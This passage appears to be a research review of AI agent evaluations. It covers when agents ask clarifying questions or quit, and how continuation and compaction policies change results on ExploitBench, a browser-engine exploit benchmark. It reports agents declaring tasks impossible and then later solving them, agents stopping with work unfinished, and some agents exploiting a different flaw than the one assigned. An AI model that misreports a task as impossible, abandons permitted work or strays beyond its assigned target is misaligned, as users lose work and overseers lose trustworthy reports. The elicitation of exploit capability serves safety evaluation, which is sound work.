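Elfeki and colleagues showed that such training can work. They trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a reward at the end for the share of blockers it had found. Asking therefore raised the total reward on average if more than a quarter of the questions targeted a blocker. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. Both asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Each also improved in the domain it hadn't trained on, though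 by less, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks in each domain.

Every HiL-Bench task has blockers, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent knows when it has enough information to proceed. *CLEAT* (2026) measures this with a mixture of vague and complete instructions. Its trained agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Some methods that asked about equally often on vague instructions differed considerably in accuracy.

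### Scaffolds that discourage questions

The HiL-Bench results came from a research scaffold whose prompt invites questions. A follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), ran the tasks in scaffolds that developers use, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Agents rarely asked questions, even though most of these scaffolds have their own tool for it. Sometimes this was because the scaffold strongly discouraged or even prevented questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code.

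The researchers then added guidance on when and how to ask, and gave the agents another question tool. The share of tasks passed rose from 7% to 53% for Codex, running GPT-5.5, and from 3% to 15% for Claude Code, running Opus 4.7. Codex improved most when the prompt included a strong warning that it would fail if it didn't ask, which raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring missing requirements from the existing code.

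These gains overstate how much the agents' judgement improved, because telling an agent that it must ask is correct on every HiL-Bench task. The same instruction could lead the agent to ask a string of pointless questions on a task that is already fully specified.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that the scaffold matters. They wrote 48 tasks in seven versions each, one with complete instructions and six in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing, and tested every combination of five models and four scaffolds in 20,160 runs. How often the agents asked for clarification varied more between scaffolds than between models, so a buyer can't predict it from the model alone.

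### Telling agents that they may quit

An agent can also respond to uncertainty by quitting. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models in 144 scenarios from the ToolEmu benchmark. A language model simulates the tools, which include bank accounts, smart locks and medical records, so the agent can't do real damage. The user's request is harmless but leaves out something important. In one example, the user asks the agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent could easily give it to the wrong person.

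The researchers tested each model with three prompts. The first was the usual prompt, with no mention of quitting. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. Under the third, the agent had to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. The third prompt's wording came from someone who hadn't seen the benchmark. Another model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

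| Model | Quit rate when it may quit | Quit rate when it must quit if unsure | Safety, usual prompt → "must quit" prompt | Helpfulness, usual prompt → "must quit" prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 19% | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
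| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 1% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

Across all 12 models, the stricter prompt raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of the scenarios and remained about as helpful as before, but its helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues think that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

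This is good evidence that quitting can be the right choice, and a test that scored only completed tasks would have missed it. It doesn't show that the stricter prompt is a good default, because the scenarios were built to contain risks, and an agent with the same prompt might also abandon many ordinary tasks.

### When one sentence changes the behaviour

METR's side can use the same numbers. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 34% or 72% of the scenarios, depending on a few sentences in its prompt. If a developer can make the model more cautious that easily, a determined user can presumably make it less cautious, so the quit rate is weak evidence of what that user could obtain. This is a strong reply for a safety evaluation, but it doesn't apply to a company choosing a coding agent, whose staff will mostly use the prompt that comes with the product. The second argument therefore mainly answers the question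 of how the product will behave.

Removing an agent's questions makes sense only if the agent doesn't need the answers. This is true of METR's self-contained tasks, but on HiL-Bench an agent that never asked would fail almost everything. To find out what a model could do on such tasks, the evaluator would have to encourage questions and answer them.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a test in which someone answers the agent's questions. They argue that a developer can choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is, for example by making a very capable agent consult its user before every action. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from lowest to highest: an operator who directs the work, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver, and an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. They agree with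 METR's side about risk, arguing that an agent that can earn money alone and one that can do so after a simple approval carry similar risks.

In their proposed test, the agent first works alone. If it doesn't reach a set success rate, it tries again with a user who can give approvals. If that isn't enough, the user may also offer advice, and so on, until the agent passes. The result is the least user involvement the agent needs to pass. The third agent on Scrambled Note would fail the first round and, if its plan was sound, pass the second once the user approved it. METR would learn that the agent can reverse the script, and the company would learn that the agent needs an approver. An approval wouldn't help the first agent, which had misread the script. It would need a much larger contribution from the user, who would have to tell it that the scrambling was reversible.

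Feng and colleagues sketch this idea but report no results. They note that starting every test with no help could take a lot of resources, because an agent at the lowest level would need five rounds.

Huang and colleagues have a less laborious way to estimate how much an answer would have helped. Nobody replied to their agents either, and the researchers note that waiting for necessary information can be appropriate even though the task stays unfinished. When an agent asked for clarification, they replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and scaffold on the complete version of the task. For instance, if the agent succeeds in two of three runs on the complete version, a run that ended with a question counts as two-thirds of a success. This assumes that the user would have supplied everything missing and that the agent would then have worked as well as if it had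 known from the start.

By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would mostly help them finish tasks and would do little to stop them from violating constraints. When the constraints were unclear or missing, the agents finished only 2.1 percentage points fewer tasks than with complete instructions, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points. The estimate credits only runs in which the agent asked, so it includes no improvement for runs in which the agent violated a constraint without asking whether there was one.

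## Do agents achieve more when they are told to carry on after stopping?

METR's case for correcting early stops depends on the assumption that agents often give up on work they could have taken further. Kang and colleagues tested this by telling two models to carry on after they first stopped work on a set of hacking tasks. The models made further progress in about half of the runs.

### The browser-engine test

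The 41 tasks come from a benchmark that Lee and Brumley (2026) introduced in *ExploitBench*. Each involves a patched flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the patch, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack inside an isolated container.

ExploitBench checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent's code only reaches the faulty part of the engine. In the next three, the agent triggers the flaw, gains some control within the engine's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain the damage), and gets past that barrier. In the top tier, the agent makes the engine run code the agent has chosen. Reaching the very top earns credit for all 16 capabilities. An agent can submit its work any number of times and keeps credit for anything it has demonstrated once. This grading suits the question because an agent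 can show progress after a stop even if it never completes an attack.

Kang and colleagues tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, under two policies, allowing up to 2,000 turns per run. Under ReAct, the benchmark's original policy, a run ends when the agent first gives a stop response or its context window is full. Under ReSum, the scaffold answers every stop response from the agent with a fixed message telling it to continue. The scaffold also compacts the conversation at 850,000 tokens, leaving the agent's files intact.

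Under ReAct, 96.7% of DeepSeek's runs and 92.7% of MiMo's ended with a stop response before the agent had used all 2,000 turns. Under ReSum, DeepSeek's average number of capabilities rose from 3.07 to 4.90, and MiMo's rose from 3.02 to 5.39.

The improvement was larger on easier tasks. Kang and colleagues split the tasks by whether Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic hadn't released to the public, had completed the attack in Lee and Brumley's tests. DeepSeek gained 2.44 capabilities on the 21 tasks that Mythos had completed and 1.20 on the other 20.

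### Progress after the first stop

ReSum both sends the agent back to work after it stops and compacts its history, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The results also come from separate runs, which can differ by chance. A better measure is how many capabilities an agent had when it first stopped and how many it added by the end of the same run.

| ReSum runs on all 41 tasks | Runs with a stop response | Runs that gained afterwards | Average gain after the first stop |
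| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 116 | 53 (46%) | 1.56 |
| MiMo | 41 | 22 (54%) | 1.90 |

For each model, roughly 80% of the difference between the two policies comes from gains made after the original rule would have ended the run. The rest presumably comes from chance differences between runs, or from runs that ReAct ended for other reasons.

Gains varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. The runs that improved gained about 3.5 capabilities each, a large increase on a 16-point scale, but more than half of DeepSeek's runs gained nothing. An evaluator who looked at only one run could easily conclude that continuing was either very valuable or useless.

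The within-run figures show that an agent's first stop often wasn't its limit, but they don't show which part of ReSum got it further. The runs include later compactions, about 3.5 per run for DeepSeek on the 21 easier tasks. An agent may have made progress because the message sent it back to work, or because a later compaction gave it a fresh start several hundred turns on. ExploitBench also never takes credit away, so an agent can't lose capabilities by continuing, and even undirected extra effort would raise the average a little.

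### Why the gains faded

The agents gained fewer capabilities as runs went on. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, stop responses rose from 1% to 42% of its turns. MiMo followed the same pattern, though it stopped less often.

By that stage, the scaffold and the agent were often just trading messages. In one DeepSeek run, the agent kept replying that it was finished and eventually repeated the same sentence over and over. Kang and colleagues define a stop burst as at least four stop responses among the agent's last 20. After the first burst, agents rarely made further progress before the next compaction or the end of the run. DeepSeek gained nothing in 96.1% of these stretches and MiMo in 99.6%. Other definitions of a burst gave similar results.

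A continuation message therefore seems to help early but do little once the agent has rejected it several times. The message can get an agent that stopped too soon working again, but it contains no new information about the task, so it is unlikely to help an agent that has run out of ideas.

Compaction shortens the agent's history, but the summary can preserve the agent's mistakes. For example, the first agent on Scrambled Note wrongly decided that the script destroyed information. If it recorded this as a fact in its summary, the restarted agent would have a good reason not to look for a way to reverse the script.

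Kang and colleagues found similar verdicts in their summaries. At least one summary declared a capability impossible in 82.9% of DeepSeek's runs and 49.4% of MiMo's. After a restart from such a summary, DeepSeek took an average of 66 turns to stop again, compared with 116 after other summaries. For MiMo the averages were 81 and 109. (These averages leave out the restarts after which the agent didn't stop again.)

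Agents were also less likely to achieve a capability after calling it impossible. DeepSeek achieved it in 10.6% of those cases, compared with 21.8% for the same capabilities in runs where it had not called them impossible. The figures for MiMo were 13.7% and 28.7%.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. Kang and colleagues counted only successes after the verdict in runs that had one, but successes at any point in the other runs. An agent that succeeded early had little reason to give a verdict. An agent may also call a capability impossible because it is stuck, in which case the verdict results from the failure. Kang and colleagues say they haven't established causation.

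But in 43 cases for DeepSeek and 18 for MiMo, the agent later achieved what it had declared impossible. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat an agent's claim that a task is impossible as evidence that the agent can't do it.

### Restarting at the right moment

Kang and colleagues changed ReSum in two ways to see whether they could keep agents productive for longer. Their new version, SCoRe, compacts the history as soon as a stop burst occurs and when the conversation reaches 850,000 tokens. The summary also has a separate section for conclusions that something is impossible, which the agent must mark as unproven. The agent can still list the specific attempts that failed.

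SCoRe was tested on the 21 tasks that Mythos had completed. Coverage in the table is the share of the 16 capabilities that an agent achieved in at least one of three runs, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Policy | Average capabilities per run | Coverage over three runs | Runs that reached the top two tiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | ReAct | 3.51 | 25.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | ReSum | 5.95 | 49.1% | 15.9% |
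| DeepSeek | SCoRe | 6.65 | 51.8% | 22.2% |
| MiMo | ReAct | 4.10 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| MiMo | ReSum | 6.38 | 53.3% | 19.0% |
| MiMo | SCoRe | 7.62 | 67.0% | 28.6% |

With SCoRe, MiMo completed the attack at least once on about 24% of the tasks and DeepSeek on about 10%, while neither completed it on any task under ReAct. This matters more to a safety evaluator than the change in the averages, because results under the original rule would have suggested that these models couldn't complete such attacks.

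In one DeepSeek run, the agent declared the remaining capabilities unattainable just before a restart. Its summary recorded that as unproven, and the agent later completed the attack. It is tempting to credit the new wording, but the researchers' other results make this doubtful. They tried each of the two changes separately with DeepSeek:

| | Verdicts left as they are | Verdicts recorded as unproven |
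| --- | --- | --- |
| Compaction only at 850,000 tokens | 5.95 | 5.32 |
| Compaction also at stop bursts | 6.14 | 6.65 |

Recording the verdicts as unproven raised the average by 0.51 when the scaffold also compacted at stop bursts, but lowered it by 0.63 when the scaffold didn't. If the verdicts were a major cause of failure, the new wording should have helped in both cases. The wording may only help an agent that restarts soon after getting stuck. With three runs on each of 21 tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance.

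The advantage also depended on the compaction threshold. When Kang and colleagues lowered it to 250,000 tokens, SCoRe averaged 5.49 capabilities and ReSum 5.68. They suspect compacting so early interrupted work that needed a long, continuous history.

They also tried three other ways of managing the history, all with the same continuation message. DeepSeek averaged 5.89 capabilities when it could hand parts of the work to temporary branches and 5.17 when the scaffold erased the history without a summary. It averaged only 4.17 when it could decide for itself when to compact the history, not much better than its 3.51 under ReAct. With the same model, message and turn limit, the gain over ReAct ranged from 0.66 to 3.14 capabilities depending on what happened to the history, so saying only that an agent was told to continue doesn't describe an evaluation very precisely.

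### What the extra progress cost

DeepSeek's average cost per run was $0.21 under ReAct, $3.36 under ReSum and $2.82 under SCoRe. For the price of one SCoRe run, an evaluator could have started about 13 new ReAct runs and ended each one when the agent first stopped. Some of those runs might have avoided the mistake that led the original agent to give up.

A single ReAct run by DeepSeek achieved about 22% of the capabilities on average, and three runs together achieved 25.3%. One ReSum run achieved about 37%. Kang and colleagues didn't test 13 fresh ReAct runs together, but these would probably still fall short of one ReSum run, because going from one run to three added so little. Rare successes might make up some of the difference.

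MiMo cost an average of $14.56 per SCoRe run, about five times as much as DeepSeek, so the researchers tested fewer policies on it.

They also point out that MiMo's 67.0% coverage exceeds the 58.6% they calculated for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from Lee and Brumley's results. This is weak evidence that MiMo is the better attacker, because MiMo had up to 2,000 turns and GPT-5.5 had 300. The comparison does show that rankings can be misleading when evaluators give models different budgets and stopping rules.

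### Coaching within 300 turns

Lee and Brumley had already tried telling agents to continue after they stopped, with less encouraging results. They ran nine models on the same 41 tasks, three times each, with a limit of 300 turns. The task prompt told agents not to give up, but some still stopped with turns left and the attack unfinished.

Lee and Brumley therefore added a second arm, a version of the test with automatic coaching. The scaffold sent a continuation message when an agent stopped calling tools. After 50 turns without a submission, it prompted the agent to submit its work. When the agent had used 75% of its turns, the scaffold instructed it to concentrate on the highest capability still within reach and not to open new lines of attack. In a third arm, GPT-5.5 worked in Codex without this coaching.

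The table shows the number of tasks, out of 41, on which each model reached a given level in at least one of three runs, first without coaching and then with it.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Completed the attack | Average cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 → 38 | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 | $204 → $299 |
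| GPT-5.5 | 27 → 32 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $51 → $67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 → 27 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $30 → $46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 → 11 | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 → 21 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 → 21 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $5.41 → $7.23 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 → 16 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $6.49 → $7.27 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.77 → $1.63 |
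| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $0.81 → $2.75 |

GPT-5.5 benefited most, gaining control inside the sandbox on nine more tasks. Kimi made smaller gains. For most of the others, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

Gemini did much worse with coaching, but its response to the messages may have had little to do with this. The coached runs had about three times as many failures in the connection to the model, and these failures ended the runs early. Gemini reached the faulty code on only 29 tasks with coaching, compared with 40 without it, which was nearly all of them. The connection failures explain this drop better than any discouraging effect of the messages.

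Mythos got past the sandbox on six more tasks when coached, but completed the attack on two fewer. The message at 75% might have persuaded it to settle for a lower capability, or the drop of two tasks may be noise. Because the coached agents were subject to all three kinds of message, the test can't separate these explanations or isolate the effect of continuing after a stop.

Lee and Brumley conclude that a lack of coaching didn't keep most models from the higher tiers. They also think the 300-turn limit wasn't the cause, because agents stalled with very different numbers of turns left. If turns had been the main constraint, most of the failed runs should have used all 300. This is a good argument against the turn limit as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out early quitting, since agents that quit early would also leave turns unused.

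The coaching results are stronger evidence on that point. If early quitting had kept the agents from achieving much more, telling them to continue should have moved more of them past the sandbox, but hardly any apart from Mythos got there. GPT-5.5's results in Codex, a better scaffold, support the same conclusion, since it achieved about as much there as with coaching, and for less money. It gained control inside the sandbox on 20 tasks, nearly as many as with coaching, and completed one attack, at an average cost of about $10 per run.

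The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kang and colleagues measured the average number of capabilities per run, so stopping early in one run out of three would lower an agent's score. Lee and Brumley's table counts a task if any of the three runs reached the level, which hides such failures. The studies also used different models, and only Kang and colleagues combined continuation with compaction.

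The longer limit may matter less. DeepSeek's gains under ReSum had nearly disappeared by turn 600, so an evaluator could have seen most of the improvement without paying for 2,000 turns. (With SCoRe, the agent continued to make progress late in the run.)

### When the agent decides that an attack is impossible

In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a larger set of 898 tasks, covering ordinary software, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each run could last two hours, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that the flaw was impossible to exploit.

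Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The newer model also worked far less, averaging 54 model calls and 14 minutes per task, compared with 286 calls and 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. An obvious explanation is that Opus 4.7 solved about half as many tasks because it quit too early. The timings give some support for this, since the tasks it solved took 22 minutes on average, longer than its overall average.

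But Opus 4.6 gained little from its persistence. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, it found nearly all of its solutions in the first 30 minutes. It solved only eight more of the 898 tasks than Opus 4.7 did. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 in two hours and kept finding solutions well after that. Early quitting may explain why Opus 4.7 fell behind Opus 4.6, but it probably explains very little of the gap between either model and Mythos.

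The comparison between the two Opus models isn't entirely fair, because the researchers ran Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting and Opus 4.7 one step lower. They chose the lower setting because Opus 4.7 so often ended its runs early.

Some of the verdicts may also have been correct. The researchers don't have a working attack for every task, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. They didn't send the agents back to work after these verdicts, so the results can't show how many were premature. Lee and Brumley's coaching arm comes closest to testing this for Opus 4.7. Coaching helped the model trigger three more flaws and get past the sandbox once, but it gained control inside the sandbox on 12 tasks with or without coaching.

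Agents don't always stop after deciding that the assigned flaw is useless. In a few of Wang and colleagues' runs, the agent looked for a different one. Those runs could capture the flag but didn't count as successes, because the task was to exploit the assigned flaw.

### A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it

Evaluators often raise an agent's budget to avoid underestimating it, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* supports this practice. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with much higher limits than usual, 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models from November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

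AISI found that the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of tokens used doubled. Each doubling requires as many additional tokens as have already been used, so later doublings cost much more than the first few. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. A full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each, so the total can still be large.

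AISI recommends deciding where to stop spending by using Irregular's measure of cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because the agent rarely succeeds, and when it is very large, because the evaluator pays for long runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. It is lowest somewhere in between. Stopping there is a sensible way to avoid waste, but an evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of a model's ability may have to spend more.

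A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops by itself. If it declares the task impossible after 3 million tokens and the scaffold ends the run, the result is the same whether the limit was 10 million or 50 million. In most of the ReAct runs in Kang and colleagues' test, the agent stopped before using all of its 2,000 available turns. An evaluator who plots success against the budget limit for such an agent will see a flat line and may conclude that the model can't do any better.

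Models vary greatly in how much of their budget they leave unused. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, some agents declared themselves done without meeting the requirements. Two models had typically used only 15% and 19% of their budgets at that point, while three others had used about 95%. A larger budget might help those three, but it wouldn't help the first two unless the scaffold stopped accepting their declarations.

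*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports an experiment of 60 runs with a limit of 5 million tokens, in which 21 runs ended because they reached the limit and 39 because the agent marked the task as complete. Some agents did substantially better when the researchers removed the limit, but most of the shortfall under study remained for other reasons.

Agents can take more actions without making more progress. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) doubled the number of actions agents could take from 8 to 16. With the higher limit, agents that knew their budget made about twice as many calls to a source that kept returning useless results, but succeeded no more often. In Lin and colleagues' BAGEN experiments, too, agents usually continued for too long on hopeless tasks.

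*Back to Basics* (2026) contains an even more direct counterexample. A web-browsing agent trained on short exercises quit longer tasks too soon, so the researchers retrained it without the final step in which it declares itself done. The retrained agent typically used all 40 of its allowed actions, but its completion rate fell from 39.2% to 34.4% on one set of tasks and rose from 20.3% to 22.5% on another. Neither difference was statistically significant. The agent had stopped early because of its training, but it also lacked the skill to combine short actions into a whole task, and having more time didn't give it that skill.

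An agent's result depends on how much of its budget it uses and how much it gains from each part. In an optimisation task, for example, the agent submits an attempt, gets a score, and tries to improve it. If the scaffold doesn't accept a final answer until the agent has used nearly all its budget, the agent may use the remainder to score old attempts again. Handing the files and a summary to a fresh agent can work better, because the new agent may resume testing ideas. A hint that a high score is possible can also help if it leads the agent to think harder about each attempt, even if the agent uses no more of its budget.

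An agent that carries on when told to, but wastes the extra budget, complicates METR's category of giving up with budget left. A message can make the agent use more of its budget, but the evaluator still doesn't know whether a better continuation policy would have produced more.

### An experiment that would settle the question

These studies don't compare runs that are identical up to the moment the agent stops. An evaluator could do this by saving the conversation, the files and the state of the target system at the agent's first stop response, and making several copies. Each copy would continue under a different policy with the same spending limit.

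Researchers already use parts of this design in coding tests. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes work by Shen and colleagues, who resume runs from intermediate states to estimate the chance of eventual success. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared letting a coding agent continue with starting a new attempt, under a shared token budget. Continuing did better in 216 of 224 configurations. But those agents were still working when a program flagged their runs as unlikely to succeed. An agent that has declared its task impossible might benefit more from a fresh start.

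For the V8 tasks, four policies would cover the main possibilities:

| After the first stop | What the comparison would show |
| --- | --- |
| Spend the money on fresh attempts that each end at their first stop | How much the evaluator could gain by simply trying again |
| Send a continuation message and leave the history as it is | Whether returning to the same work beats trying again |
| Compact the history, with any verdicts left in the summary | Whether a shorter history helps, compared with the message alone |
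| Compact the history and record verdicts of impossibility as unproven | Whether the verdicts themselves hold the agent back |

The evaluator would branch every run that stopped, including those that looked hopeless, and repeat each policy several times because agents' results vary. The budget after the stop would need to be small enough for the agent in the second group to finish without filling its context window. Otherwise, some runs would end early for an unrelated reason, and the groups would no longer use equal amounts of the budget.

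The score would be the number of capabilities the agent added after the stop. For the fresh attempts, the evaluator would count only capabilities that the original run hadn't already achieved. On ordinary coding tasks, the evaluator would also have to check the final state of the work, because later edits can undo a correct fix, as Kim and colleagues found in a study that *Termination Lag* cites.

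With a cheap model such as DeepSeek, the experiment would cost up to about $2,000, compared with the $2,356 Kang and colleagues spent on their main DeepSeek experiments. This assumes that an evaluator saves three runs on each of the 21 tasks, tries all four policies three times from every stop, and spends up to $2.61 per try. That limit is the average extra cost of DeepSeek's SCoRe runs over its ReAct runs, and would pay for about 12 fresh attempts.

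## How far does unfinished work depend on the scaffold?

An agent that says a browser flaw can't be exploited may be right, but there is no such doubt about business tasks with a known solution. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) generated 1,050 such tasks and kept only those that a rule-based program could complete with the tools the agents would have. The five models they tested still often stopped with most of the work undone. But one of them did far better on 50 of the tasks in a different scaffold, so the model alone can't explain its failures.

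### Larger tasks and earlier stops

The tasks simulate work in seven settings, including finance, logistics and documentation. In a documentation task, the agent writes pages that depend on earlier pages, obtains engineering and security sign-offs, publishes each page and updates a tracker. Liu and colleagues measured a task's size by the number of tokens in the reference program's tool calls and their results. They used five size bands of 210 tasks each, from 64K (up to about 65,000 tokens) to 1M (up to about a million). Larger tasks mostly require more of the same work. The documentation tasks, for example, grow from 6–10 pages to 52–105.

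Each agent gets a limited number of tool calls, which depends on the reference program:

Allowance = R + A/2, rounded up

R is the number of calls the program made, and A is the number of those that carried out business operations instead of looking something up. If the program made 400 calls and 300 were operations, the agent is allowed 550. The allowance can't be much more than one and a half times R, so an agent with over half of it left has made fewer than about three-quarters as many calls as the program. Successful runs typically needed about 10% more calls than the program, so in this test an agent that stops with over half its allowance left has almost always left work unfinished.

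To stop, the agent sends a "final" message. The instructions allow this even if the task is incomplete, and the agent is asked to state what remains unfinished and why it is stopping. The scaffold then prompts the agent to confirm, without indicating whether anything is missing. If the agent sends another final message, the run ends.

Liu and colleagues scored the share of local goals, such as published pages or accepted bookings, that each agent completed, and whether it completed the whole task. The table compares the smallest and largest bands.

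| Model | Local goals completed, 64K → 1M | Whole tasks completed, 64K → 1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% → 73.4% | 90.0% → 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% → 48.9% | 82.9% → 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% → 56.1% | 74.8% → 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% → 21.3% | 78.6% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% → 34.1% | 51.4% → 1.9% |

Only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed because the agent ran out of calls, while 2,558 ended when the agent submitted a final answer that failed. Liu and colleagues measured the share of these failed answers that came from agents with less than a quarter of their goals completed and more than half of their allowance left. It was 2.4% in the smallest band, 15.3% in the middle one and 54.0% in the largest. (These figures leave out a few answers missing either measurement.) The last figure is 58.9% if the cutoff for unused allowance is 40% and 47.5% if it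 is 60%, so the pattern doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

Gemini and GPT show this in different ways. The table covers only their failed final answers.

| Model and band | Median share of goals completed | Median allowance unused | Under a quarter done, over half unused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 64K | 66.7% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 256K | 25.0% | 44.7% | 36.6% |
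| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1M | 1.2% | 96.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 64K | 66.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 256K | 45.6% | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1M | 17.1% | 53.9% | 48.1% |

Gemini's results are hard to explain by a lack of skill. It completed about 97% of the bookings in the smallest logistics tasks, or 15 of the 16 in each task. In the largest tasks, which have 224 to 320 bookings, it completed 0.4%, or about one per task. The large tasks are also harder because their routes have eight legs instead of four, but an agent that can arrange 15 bookings should usually manage more than one. GPT completed about 12 bookings on the small tasks and roughly 30 to 45 on the large ones, so it did more work when there was more to do but still stopped far short of finishing.

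In one of the largest documentation tasks, GPT completed 11 of 81 pages and submitted a final answer. The scaffold asked it to confirm, and it submitted again without calling another tool. It had used 172 of its 1,715 calls, or about 16 per page. At that rate, all 81 pages would have taken around 1,270 calls, well under the limit. The scaffold hadn't yet compacted the history, so information lost in compaction can't explain the decision either.

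The scaffold didn't make early stopping inevitable. On one of the largest logistics tasks, Grok completed all 256 bookings after 3,571 tool calls, 170 of which produced errors. Models differed widely under the same rules, so some of the early stopping clearly comes from the models.

### The same 50 tasks in Codex

Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, ten from each band, with the same allowances and reasoning setting. Under the common scaffold, GPT succeeded on 9 of these tasks (18%), submitted a failing answer on 38 and ran out of calls on 3. In Codex, it succeeded on 42 (84%) and submitted a failing answer on 8. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

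The gap of 66 percentage points between Codex and the common scaffold can't be credited to stopping rules alone, because the two setups differed in several other ways, any of which could have caused it. In Codex, the agent called the business operations directly, while the common scaffold made it write each request in a fixed text format and work through a separate layer of skills. The Codex runs also used Codex's own compaction method and a different provider route to the model.

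The instructions may have differed too. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) quotes logged Codex sessions in which the built-in instructions tell the agent to run tests and do whatever it needs to complete the task. If GPT received a similar instruction in the finance test, that instruction may have caused some of the improvement.

The results under the common scaffold also suggest that giving up early wasn't GPT's main problem on the finance tasks. Across all 150 of them, it completed between 86% and 94% of its local goals in every band, but no more than 17% of whole tasks in any band except the smallest. It usually did most of the work but missed something that the finished release required, so Codex must have helped mainly with the last part. These results are weak evidence about the documentation and logistics tasks, where GPT often stopped with most of the work undone, and which the researchers didn't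 run in Codex.

Sometimes a scaffold ends a run that the agent was ready to continue. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), one version of the scaffold required agents to attach a status marker to their messages and ended the run if the marker was missing. This rule ended 22.7% of runs, typically while the agent was still clarifying the task. Only 1.6% ended because the agent claimed too early that it had finished.

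### Scores that depend on the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. GAIA is a set of general-assistant questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and work through several steps. Starace preregistered the hypotheses and tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was an ordinary ReAct loop. The second had the model write a plan and then carry it out in a fresh conversation. The third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that decided whether the work was complete or needed revision.

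Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions correctly in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap was the largest for any model. The calculation excludes runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. Opus gained the most of the three Claude models on these questions, although Starace had expected scaffolds to matter less for stronger models. GPT-5.5's gap on the same questions was only 6 points.

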